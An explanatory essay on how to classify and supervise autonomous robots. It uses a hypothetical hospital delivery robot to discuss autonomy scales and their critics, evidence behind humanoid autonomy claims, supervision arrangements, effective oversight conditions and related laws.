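A small software change can also raise a robot's level on one scale but not on another. If the robot now takes its detour unless the technician objects, it rises from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It stays at level 4 on SAE's scale because it still stops safely without help. On Beer and colleagues' scale, it could now be at level 6 or level 9, since both describe a person who watches and may step in. A contract that specifies a level should therefore name the scale and the function, and describe what the person has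 to do.

### The case against levels

In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy. The board objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on designing how computers and people work together, and that they wrongly suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. It proposed instead to specify which decisions people and machines make at each rank of command, how that division changes during a mission, and the trade-offs of each choice. A hospital could do the same by listing the decisions of the porter, the technician and the robot, with a separate list for nights when the lifts are out of order.

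The board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to list what they saw as common misconceptions in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The list, which the University of Colorado Boulder reproduces, includes the ideas that autonomy has clearly separated levels and that it has only one dimension. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to choose what to do. One robot can have more self-sufficiency but less self-directedness than another, so a single scale can't rank every pair of robots.

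Another of the myths is that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate. *Autonomy* supports the case against this myth with a different scale, which runs from direct control by a person to collaboration between equals. A robot at the top of that scale must sometimes work alone and sometimes with people, so collaboration may be harder to achieve than full autonomy. A buyer who assumes that the most advanced robot is the one with the least human contact could therefore choose the wrong machine.

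The fullest debate was in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. David Kaber, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, opened it with an article on the assumptions behind levels, and other specialists replied. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms Kaber discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

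Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went furthest, suggesting that the field might have to abandon levels. Researchers had hoped that levels would predict how well people perform with a given design. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments seemed to support this, but only four of the experiments included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning found little evidence for the predicted pattern across those four and their own study of nuclear plant operators. Five studies can't rule out an effect, but they give a hospital little reason to rely on the prediction.

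Their evidence from aviation more directly challenges the use of levels as a classification. They quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had strictly defined each level of cockpit automation for their pilots. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. Several airlines concluded that their definitions "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist", and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

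Jamieson and Skraaning add an example from oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is harder to dismiss because they had used levels in training and in flight before revising them.

Jamieson and Skraaning also point out that J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking, although controlling a car's speed is part of driving. Two cars at the same level can therefore differ in whether they brake for a pedestrian the driver has not seen.

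Their last objection is that levels distract designers from other questions. While planning how people would run highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represented them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels.

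### The defenders' replies

Kaber accepted that the experiments conflict. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he kept levels because they are convenient and because specialists have nothing better to offer designers. He wanted to describe each level in more detail and include its likely effects on people. For example, his version of SAE's level 3 gave the person more to do in navigating and in monitoring the road and the system. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a poor predictor. They are right about prediction, but Kaber's more detailed descriptions could still help a supervisor who needs to know what to do.

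In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the four-function model he had helped create. He argued that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Mica Endsley also found levels useful but wanted a model that covered more of the design, according to Kaber's (2019) summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level as one of several choices, along with which function to automate and when. The level for a task can also change as needs change. This answers much of the airlines' complaint, because a pilot or a hospital robot no longer needs one level for everything.

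Other contributors offered a more limited defense. Burns, in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agreed with Kaber but called for richer models and more studies of people at work. Sheridan, who helped invent the ten levels, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science. EE World quotes him as saying that the design of large systems would remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

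According to Kaber, Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. But classification is useful for oversight. Critics make a strong case against using levels to predict human performance and against giving a complicated machine a single number. A hospital can still state, for each kind of decision its robot makes, whether a technician must approve it, may veto it or is only told about it afterwards.

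### What a level tells an overseer

A level is most useful for assigning duties. SAE's levels suit staffing decisions because they distinguish a person who must watch constantly from one who only has to respond when called. Sheridan and Verplank's levels suit decisions about the robot's permissions, such as whether it may enter a lift before anyone answers its request. Beer and colleagues' scale is better for describing the robot as a whole to a buyer who has not seen it work.

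None of these levels indicates how much harm the robot can do or how quickly. Suppose the delivery robot weighs 100 kg with its load and moves at 1 m/s, while a hospital bed mover weighs 400 kg and moves at 1.5 m/s. Both choose their own routes and report afterwards, so both are at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The bed mover has nine times the kinetic energy, 450 joules against 50. If a technician needs ten seconds to notice a fault and stop the robot, the delivery robot travels 10 metres in that time and the bed mover 15. Kaber similarly observes that SAE's levels do not address safety issues.

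Even if the delivery robot is too slow and light to hurt anyone in a collision, it could still leave the wrong medicine on a ward. The hospital can correct the mistake if a nurse checks the label before giving the medicine, but that may be impossible once a patient has swallowed it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) combines five levels of autonomy for AI in software security with five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to attack. These criteria would distinguish a robot carrying clean sheets from one carrying morphine, even if both had the same level on every autonomy scale.

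A level also leaves out how often the robot needs help and who else could give it. According to Kaber's summary, Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 exchange, distinguished who does a piece of work from who is able to do it. If only one technician can approve detours, a level 5 robot that needs a detour while that technician is away has to wait, and the medicine it carries arrives late.

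## Checking a claim that a robot works without people

A manufacturer can call its robot fully autonomous after filming a single trip on which nobody helped. A buyer relying on that claim needs records of many trips, including the failures, that show who was connected to the robot at the time. Home humanoids are a good test case because at least one company is selling a robot that its employees will operate remotely for part of the housework.

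### Evidence to ask for

The table lists what a hospital could request from the maker of its delivery robot.

| Evidence | Question for the maker | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task and setting | What counts as a finished delivery, on which floors and at what hours? | A trip down an empty corridor at night passes for one at visiting time |
| Every run | How many trips did the robot attempt, and how did each end? | The maker shows only the successes |
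| Interventions | How many were there, of what kind, and how long did each take? | Approvals disappear from the count because nobody steered |
| Remote staff | Who could see through the cameras or send commands, and what did they send? | A technician in another building does the hard part |
| People on site | Who cleared the route or reset the robot? | Staff remove obstacles before the robot meets them |
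| Lost connection | What does the robot do if the link to its operator fails? | The robot stops in a fire door |
| Version | Did the software change during the trials? | The maker pools the best results of several versions |

A buyer can also cut the robot's internet connection and watch what happens. If the robot stops at the next closed door, it probably needed something from the other end of the connection, though not necessarily a person. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that tidies a kitchen while OpenAI's GPT Astra model chooses where it goes and what it picks up. If the model runs in a distant data centre, cutting the connection would stop the robot even though no person was helping it.

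A short test can also miss a robot's dependence on people. The hospital robot works for 28 minutes on average before it needs help, so it has an 84 percent chance of getting through a five-minute test without help. A better test is to disconnect only the operators' consoles for a whole shift.

### How little a clean demonstration proves

Suppose a robot needs help on a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance of *n* runs in a row without help is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* such runs, statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate of intervention to be the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. This 95 percent upper bound equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

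| Clean runs in a row | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A robot that needs help on one delivery in ten could therefore still complete thirty in a row without help. To show that the robot needs help on fewer than one in a thousand, the maker would need about 3,000 deliveries in a row without help. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours, or about two months of daily eight-hour shifts.

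Even these bounds are too optimistic if the runs resemble each other. If the robot makes thirty trips down the same corridor on one quiet morning, the hospital learns little about how it will perform in the afternoon, when visitors arrive and beds block the way.

The calculation also fails if the maker chooses which runs to show. A robot that succeeds on 9 percent of its attempts has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30. If its maker filmed all 30 and published only the best one, a viewer could not tell this robot from one that always succeeds. In *Home robots already walk* (2026), The Next Web asks 1X, a maker of home humanoids, to show its robot doing an ordinary chore from start to finish on its own. That would be more informative than the clips of finger movements the article criticises, but it would still be one run.

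### What 1X's NEO does by itself

NEO is a 30-kilogram humanoid that 1X, a California company, put on sale in October 2025 for $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in the launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. For chores it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with a "1X Expert", who works remotely.

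1X's product page, *NEO*, says the robot works "autonomously by default", but offers early buyers only "foundational autonomy". More usefully, the page gives getting the door as an example of autonomy and laundry as an example of a job for an Expert. The launch statement had listed folding laundry among the chores NEO would do at the click of a button, so a buyer who read only that could easily expect the robot to do it alone.

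When the Wall Street Journal tested 1X's NEO in October 2025, a person controlled the robot remotely, which is teleoperation by any definition in use. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the Journal's narration, which described a person with a headset and controllers as "the one actually operating Neo". NEO loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from a refrigerator, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it did none of the test's tasks autonomously. 1X says that the Expert will "guide" or "remotely supervise" the robot. These words suggest a person who watches and advises, which is far less than the operator did in the test.

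That test took place more than a year ago, and 1X has made stronger claims since. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told one reviewer that every action labelled as AI in the launch video was "100% autonomous", and that 1X hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous" robot in 2026. A 1X researcher went further in a January 2026 press release, carried by AAP as *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, saying that a new model could turn any prompt into "a fully autonomous robot action". In the spring, OODA Loop relayed a report that 1X had not specified which of NEO's functions would be fully autonomous. A buyer also needs a success rate, because a robot can act autonomously and still fail at the task.

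In July, 1X announced new hands for its NEO robot. *NEO’s Hands* (1X, 2026) claims that NEO "can now perform virtually any task a human can do with their hands", and lists pouring tea and sorting grapes, but doesn't state what controlled the hands in the accompanying clips. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in WIRED, reported that engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements or controlled them remotely. A robot can perform a preprogrammed movement without an operator, but if it does so without using its sensors, it isn't autonomous under ISO's definition, and it will miss the cup if someone has moved it.

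An owner who wants the robot to do harder chores has to let a remote operator see inside the house. Компьютерра reports that buyers of the first robots must agree to 1X's staff seeing them and their home through the cameras. An operator may connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during the session. The owner can also have people's faces blurred and, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, keep a remotely controlled robot out of rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms.

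TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that owners who don't want to help improve NEO can opt out. Opting out of having recordings used for training would not stop a remote operator from seeing the kitchen while using NEO to load the dishwasher, so an owner has reason to decide on the two permissions separately. An owner who refuses all remote sessions keeps only the chores that NEO can do alone, so it is worth asking for a list of those before paying.

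The contract for reserving a robot gives the buyer little to enforce. The company 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describes the robot's specifications and performance data as "no more than a general illustration", not a warranty, and limits 1X's liability to the $200 deposit. Any promise about autonomous chores would have to appear in the separate terms of sale, which buyers accept later.

Little evidence has come from owners so far. In spring 2026, Oitzman wrote in The Robot Report that 1X was using its production line to supply its own research and home tests. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries.

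### What other makers state in their videos

Viewers often can't tell from a robot video whether a person was in control. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six humanoid robot makers for a statement about autonomy, either in the video or on the maker's page. Three videos, all from the American company Figure, claimed autonomy. One from AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five had no statement (three from Boston Dynamics, one from Unitree and one from UBTECH), and Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X. None of the ten indicated when a person was steering.

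Ten videos are a small sample, and a missing label isn't evidence of teleoperation. Unitree had marked another post "Fully Autonomous" in September, so it evidently knows that viewers care whether a robot is autonomous. Its unlabelled launch post for a new robot got 14.7 million impressions on X.

Some makers have disclosed remote control only after showing the robot to the public. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, then wrote in a follow-up post that it could not yet do this autonomously. At a Tesla event that October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and Bloomberg later reported that people had helped control them remotely. In both cases, many viewers had formed an impression before they learned about the operators.

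Huh and colleagues label the clips of their humanoid's skills with the playback speed and note where the robot had to retry. One clip starts at 14 times normal speed. A label showing who was in control would be just as easy to add.

### Trials that include the failures

Figure has published much better evidence than a video. In September 2026 it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes near San Francisco that its robots had never entered. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56 percent. A version without Figure's pretraining on recordings of human behaviour had a 9 percent success rate.

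According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, partly finished work scored nothing, and a trial failed if a person intervened for safety. Figure also used one fixed version of the model for each task. Beforehand, people trained the robot on the same three tasks elsewhere, and they set out the objects before each trial. That limits how far the result applies to other chores, but the successful trials still count as fully autonomous.

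The 183 failures matter more to a household than the 237 successes, because a person has to finish making the bed after each failure. If the trials were independent, the true success rate would probably lie between about 52 and 61 percent. The uncertainty is likely larger, because the robot made an average of 14 trials per home, and a narrow bedroom could cause several of them to fail. Figure also ran the test itself. Its chief executive posted four hours of footage (Adcock, 2026), which lets outsiders check some of the trials but not the full count.

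*SRT-H* (2025), by Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, describes a surgical robot tested on a small sample of eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot placed clips on the duct and the artery and then cut them. One part of its software chose each step and gave instructions in words, including corrections after a mistake, and another part turned those instructions into movements. The robot completed the procedure on all eight gallbladders, and the team reported that nobody intervened.

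People still prepared the tissue beforehand, and they changed the robot's instruments and loaded its clips during each run. The team evidently treated these changes as part of the procedure. On the stricter test of contribution, the robot was fully autonomous between changes but only partially autonomous over the whole sequence. The team claimed autonomy only for one step of an operation. Eight runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of 31 percent on the failure rate. The organs also had no blood flow and were not in a living patient, so the robot did not have to handle breathing or bleeding.

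Not every surgical robot needs to pass such a test. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates robots that handle the thread while a surgeon stitches. The surgeon is meant to take part throughout, so counting interventions would be a poor way to measure how well the robot does its part.

### Why intervention counts are hard to compare

The longest public record of interventions comes from California, which for years required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements". The state defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Companies judged for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety.

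Google's first report, which covered the 14 months to November 2015, shows how much the count depends on that judgement. Google said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements: 272 in which the car detected a failure and 69 in which the driver took over for safety. It used simulations to estimate what the car would have done if the driver had not acted. This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous faults, but a rival with an identical car would have seemed many times worse if it had reported every takeover.

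The reports have other weaknesses as a way to rank companies. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco. A company that wants a low number also has a reason to let its drivers wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. Remote advice doesn't count as a disengagement if the car stays in autonomous mode, so the reports don't show how often remote staff help, which seven vehicle companies have refused to disclose.

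The same problem would arise with the hospital delivery robot. Suppose it requests help 16 times in an eight-hour shift, nine times for approval of a detour, four times for an answer about a door, twice for remote driving and once for a lift over a door sill.

| What the maker counts as an intervention | Number per shift | Average working time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Any contribution by a person | 16 | 28 minutes |
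| A person moves the robot | 3 | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| A person drives it remotely | 2 | 3 hours 44 minutes |
| A person prevents a collision | 0 | None in the shift |

All four rows describe the same shift and the same robot. A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask both makers for the full log of human contacts and apply the same definition to both logs, preferably after each robot has worked the same wards at the same hours.

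## Choosing what the human supervisor does

A log of human contacts shows a hospital what help its robot has needed, but the hospital still has to decide how its staff should supervise it. A supervisor can approve each action before the robot takes it, watch with the power to veto, stay on call until the robot asks for help, or review the records afterwards. Few robots suit just one of these arrangements. On a single trip, the delivery robot may choose a corridor and unlock a drawer of morphine, and a mistake with the drawer could do far more harm than choosing the wrong corridor.

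### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person must see | How fast they must act | Main cost | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The proposed action, the reason for it and the robot's surroundings | At their own pace, if the robot can wait safely | The robot stands still until someone answers | Bad decisions that are visible in advance |
| Watch and veto | The robot's movements and its next step, all the time | Before the harm happens | A person's full attention | Slow faults, including those the robot hasn't detected |
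| Stay on call | The request and what led up to it | Before the wait itself does harm | Short spells of work, with someone always available | Faults that the robot detects |
| Review afterwards | Complete records and the result of each delivery | Before the harm becomes permanent or the fault recurs | Time to read the records | Repeated faults, and single mistakes that staff can still put right |

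Some more invented figures show how much time each role takes. Suppose the hospital robot makes 36 deliveries in an eight-hour shift, each with six decisions that a technician could approve, such as entering a lift. At 20 seconds each, the 216 approvals take 72 minutes, while the robot stands still. Watching with a veto takes the whole eight hours. A technician on call spends about 32 minutes helping, but somebody has to be available for the rest of the shift. Reviewing six deliveries at five minutes each takes half an hour.

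The review takes little time because it covers a random sample of only six of the shift's 36 deliveries, so it has a five-in-six chance of missing any single mistake. It does better with a fault that recurs. If the robot uses the wrong locker on three of the 36 deliveries, the chance that the sample contains none of the three is (30 × 29 × 28)/(36 × 35 × 34), or about 0.57. The supervisor therefore has a 43 percent chance of finding the fault by reviewing one shift and about a 94 percent chance by reviewing five, but by the end of the fifth shift the robot has put 15 boxes in the wrong place.

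Whether a robot works under approval or a veto depends on what it does when nobody answers its request. If it goes ahead, the supervisor has a veto, even if the hospital calls the arrangement approval. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) distinguishes a robot that gives advice, which a person is free to ignore, from one that requests authorization before it acts. In the paper's model, the outcome of a proposal also depends on how control is divided and how much attention the person has available. If attention is low, the person may ignore a suggestion and the robot may switch to a fallback, a safe state such as stopping at the side of the corridor.

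The model assumes that the software has an accurate measure of how attentive the person is. A real robot would have to infer this, perhaps from how recently the technician touched the console, but the technician may have touched it without reading it.

Approval also works better if it is an independent judgement. Ghanem recommends that people decide what they would do before seeing the machine's recommendation. For a detour, the technician would pick a route on a map before seeing the robot's choice. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it makes sense only for decisions worth the delay.

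### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

People often describe these arrangements by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. In Ghanem's scale for software security, someone *in* the loop approves each action. Someone *on* the loop supervises a machine that acts within preset limits. This person can veto its actions or halt it, and later checks a sample of what it did. Someone *out of* the loop finds out only afterwards, if at all, what the machine did.

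Other writers use the phrases more loosely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) refers to operators who are "in or on, or half in" the loop. Being on call has no obvious place in the scheme. A technician who answers one question from the delivery robot is in the loop for that decision but not for the rest of the trip.

Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are about whether people mean "in the loop" or "on the loop". The difference matters a lot to a buyer, because a supplier who promises "a human in the loop" could mean that someone approves every lift ride or only that the robot can phone for help. As with a numbered level, the contract has to describe the person's part, including how long they have to respond and what the robot does if they don't.

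### A rule for choosing

The supervisor's role depends mainly on whether anyone can undo harm from the robot and how fast that harm develops. The hospital can compare that speed with its takeover time, the time from a warning or visible fault until a person has taken effective control.

- If the harm would be permanent and the robot can safely wait before acting, a person should approve the action.
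- If the harm would be permanent and there is no good moment to wait, a person should watch with a veto, provided that the harm develops well after the takeover time has passed.
- If permanent harm would develop faster than that, the robot must prevent it by itself or not do the task at all.
- If staff can undo the harm, a person can be on call for problems that the robot detects and review the records for those it doesn't.

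| What the robot does | How fast harm develops | Can anyone undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the morphine drawer after a nurse's code fails | As soon as the wrong person takes the drug | Not once a patient has swallowed it | A pharmacist approves |
| Turns towards an isolation ward 60 metres away by mistake | In one minute | Not if it spreads an infection | A technician watches and can veto |
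| Meets a patient who steps out 1.5 metres ahead | In 1.5 seconds | Not if the patient breaks a hip | The robot brakes by itself |
| Stops behind a bed | Over many minutes, as the medicine becomes late | Usually | A technician is on call |
| Takes a detour along an approved corridor | Over a few minutes | Yes | Someone reviews a sample of detours |

For the isolation ward, a locked door or a boundary in the robot's map would be better than the technician, because it would work even when nobody was looking. A veto is most useful in the first weeks on a new ward, before the hospital knows what boundaries it needs.

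Letting the robot choose its own detours would save the most time. Nine of its 16 requests for help in a shift are for approval of a detour. Without them the robot would make seven requests, and its average working time between requests would rise from 28 minutes to 64. Before making the change, the hospital should check how often technicians have refused a detour and why. If they often refused because a corridor was full of patients, that corridor shouldn't be on the approved list.

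Harm that is easy to undo at first can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. If a robot delivers insulin to the wrong ward, a nurse can collect it ten minutes later, but a review at the end of the shift is too late for a patient who needed it before lunch. The robot could alert the pharmacy if nobody has opened the locker within ten minutes. A person on call could then deal with a fault that otherwise only a review would catch.

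Ghanem's own rule also gives most weight to whether people can reverse an action, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". It defines urgency as the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. When this ratio is too low for a person to approve each action, an accountable person can set limits in advance, and the machine acts at its own speed within them. For braking, this means someone at the hospital approves the robot's top speed and stopping distance before it is used around patients.

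The rule permits more autonomy where an independent check exists, such as a barcode reader that confirms the locker, and less where an attacker could manipulate what the machine detects. Ghanem designed it for software, where engineers can often restore an earlier version after a mistake. A robot's physical mistakes are rarely that easy to reverse, so a hospital applying the rule should be more cautious about classifying an action as reversible.

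Ghanem argues that people who approve a large volume of actions become complacent and catch fewer errors than they would by auditing a sample of well-limited actions. Ghanem infers this from research on complacency rather than from a side-by-side measurement of the two arrangements, but it still gives the hospital a reason to require approval only for the few decisions that need it.

### Contact without control

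Someone can be in contact with a robot all day without controlling what matters most. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person "in the loop" may influence some parts of a process but not the most morally important ones. The person may also lack the information or the options to make a real choice. They cite the example of someone who just pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.

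A technician who approves every lift ride is in a similar position if the console doesn't show what the robot is carrying. She could approve all 216 rides in a shift and still not prevent morphine from reaching the wrong ward.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out what a supervisor needs beyond contact. They say the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table's examples and checks apply these conditions to the hospital.

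| Condition | What it requires | How the technician could fail it | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Her stop command takes five seconds to arrive, and the robot travels five metres | Stop a moving robot from the console and measure how far it goes |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, her options and their effects | The camera shows the corridor but not the load | Pause a trip and ask her what the robot is carrying and what she could do |
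| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She has watched uneventful trips for seven hours | Stage a harmless fault late in the shift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Her bonus depends on the number of deliveries | Find out what happens to staff who stop a robot unnecessarily |

A supervisor can appear to have causal power when she has none. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace where her actions are ignored by default. She can also lose that power if she has only a fraction of a second to override the system.

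Self-control doesn't require slow deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who instinctively hits the stop button just before a factory robot injures someone as exercising self-control, although they accept that others might call this a reflex rather than a decision.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. A hospital therefore can't make the technician morally responsible for collisions just by writing it into her job description. If her stop command arrives too late to prevent a collision, she has no causal power over it, and the responsibility lies with whoever knew about the delay and could have fixed it.

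Holding supervisors to account can also backfire. If the technician has to write a report each time she overrules the robot but not when she agrees with it, she may let a doubtful decision pass. The hospital could instead ask her for a short reason in a random sample of cases, including both those where she agreed and those where she overruled it.

The four conditions are close to true by definition, since someone who has the power to prevent harm, knows how, is able to act and wants to will usually prevent it. They are most useful for finding what is missing when oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues say effectiveness comes in degrees but do not specify how much is enough for a particular job. They also call for empirical studies to validate ways of overseeing systems.

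*Don't blame me* (2026) provides some evidence on how supervisors see their own role. In its study, people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than people who had one. This result concerns how people felt, so it doesn't show that the first group supervised worse. But a technician who thinks her actions won't affect the outcome has little reason to stay alert.

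Satisfying work could make supervisors more likely to have good intentions, though designers can't prevent bad ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research into work design to add practical advice to the four conditions. It suggests that supervisors should be able to master the task and see their contribution as meaningful.

### Meaningful human control of a robot nobody is steering

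Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to a supervisor, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether a whole system of machines, people and rules is under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should control the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that required.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process behind their actions doesn't respond well enough to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a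 robot as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it, even when circumstances change. One system that failed this condition was an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It gave good answers on ordinary pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

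The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car properly at the time of a crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

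Suppose the delivery robot works at three in the morning with nobody steering or watching it. The hospital can test tracking by changing one relevant fact at a time. Stopping in the middle of the corridor is safe when a visitor walks towards the robot, but when a resuscitation team runs towards it, the robot should clear the way. A robot that stops in both cases detects an obstacle but doesn't respond to the team's need to get past.

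The hospital could improve the robot's software or keep it out of the corridors the team uses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept either kind of solution. They give the example of separate lanes for driverless vehicles that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists.

To test tracing, the hospital looks for one person who meets both requirements. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the robot's sensors sometimes miss glass doors, but thinks the hospital is responsible for where it drives. The hospital's facilities manager accepts that responsibility but believes the robot detects glass. Neither meets both requirements, so the robot fails the test even though nobody meant to avoid responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

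The hospital can close the gap by giving the manager the test results and training her to understand them before she approves the routes. In Ghanem's framework, she would be the accountable owner, who sets the limits and answers for the outcome even when nobody approves individual actions.

A robot can therefore be fully autonomous and still be under meaningful human control. Conversely, a robot that a porter steers all day may meet neither condition for such control, if it ignores the joystick in situations that nobody at the supplier or the hospital understands.

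The philosopher Peter Asaro rejects control this indirect, arguing that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda, who has written about military targeting, replies that commanders keep control if they follow proper procedures before launching a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time or place. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may have to assess things such as the weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and the presence of civilians. The main question is whether someone can understand the situation well enough in advance, which is much easier for a known set of hospital corridors than for a battlefield.

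The account has limits that matter for a hospital. A system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. The account also doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond, which depends on the setting.

A robot can satisfy tracking while disregarding the person beside it, provided that it responds to the relevant reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. It is reasonable for the robot to disregard a visitor who wants it to hurry, but a nurse who sees it blocking a patient's path needs to be able to stop it herself. The hospital should therefore apply Sterz and colleagues' conditions to anyone it expects to intervene, and apply tracking and tracing to the service as a whole.

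### What four legal texts require

Laws and policies differ on what the human supervisor does. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) cover many kinds of robot. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers road vehicles in Great Britain, and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons.

| Text | With an active supervisor | Without one | When it applies |
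|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The supervisor must be able to understand, override and stop the system | No separate rule: the design must still allow effective oversight | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Machinery Regulation | The supervisor receives information and can stop or restart the machine or send it to a safe position | A machine that needs a supervisory function may not run while the function is off | From 20 January 2027 |
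| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A "user-in-charge" must be ready to take over but doesn't answer for the automated driving | A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems | In stages: the government's target for full implementation is the second half of 2027 |
| Directive 3000.09 | An operator selects the targets or can halt the attack | Senior officials normally review the weapon before development and before use | Since January 2023, in its current form |

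Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues quote, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to override it or stop it in a safe state. These measures apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article doesn't require a person to approve or watch every action.

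Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in the Act, but little about the fourth, fitting intentions. They also criticise the list for mixing one very specific requirement, the stop button, with vague ones, and for not requiring the supervisor to understand the system's inputs. A technician who understands the delivery robot's chosen route but doesn't know what its sensors have missed would still struggle to judge the route.

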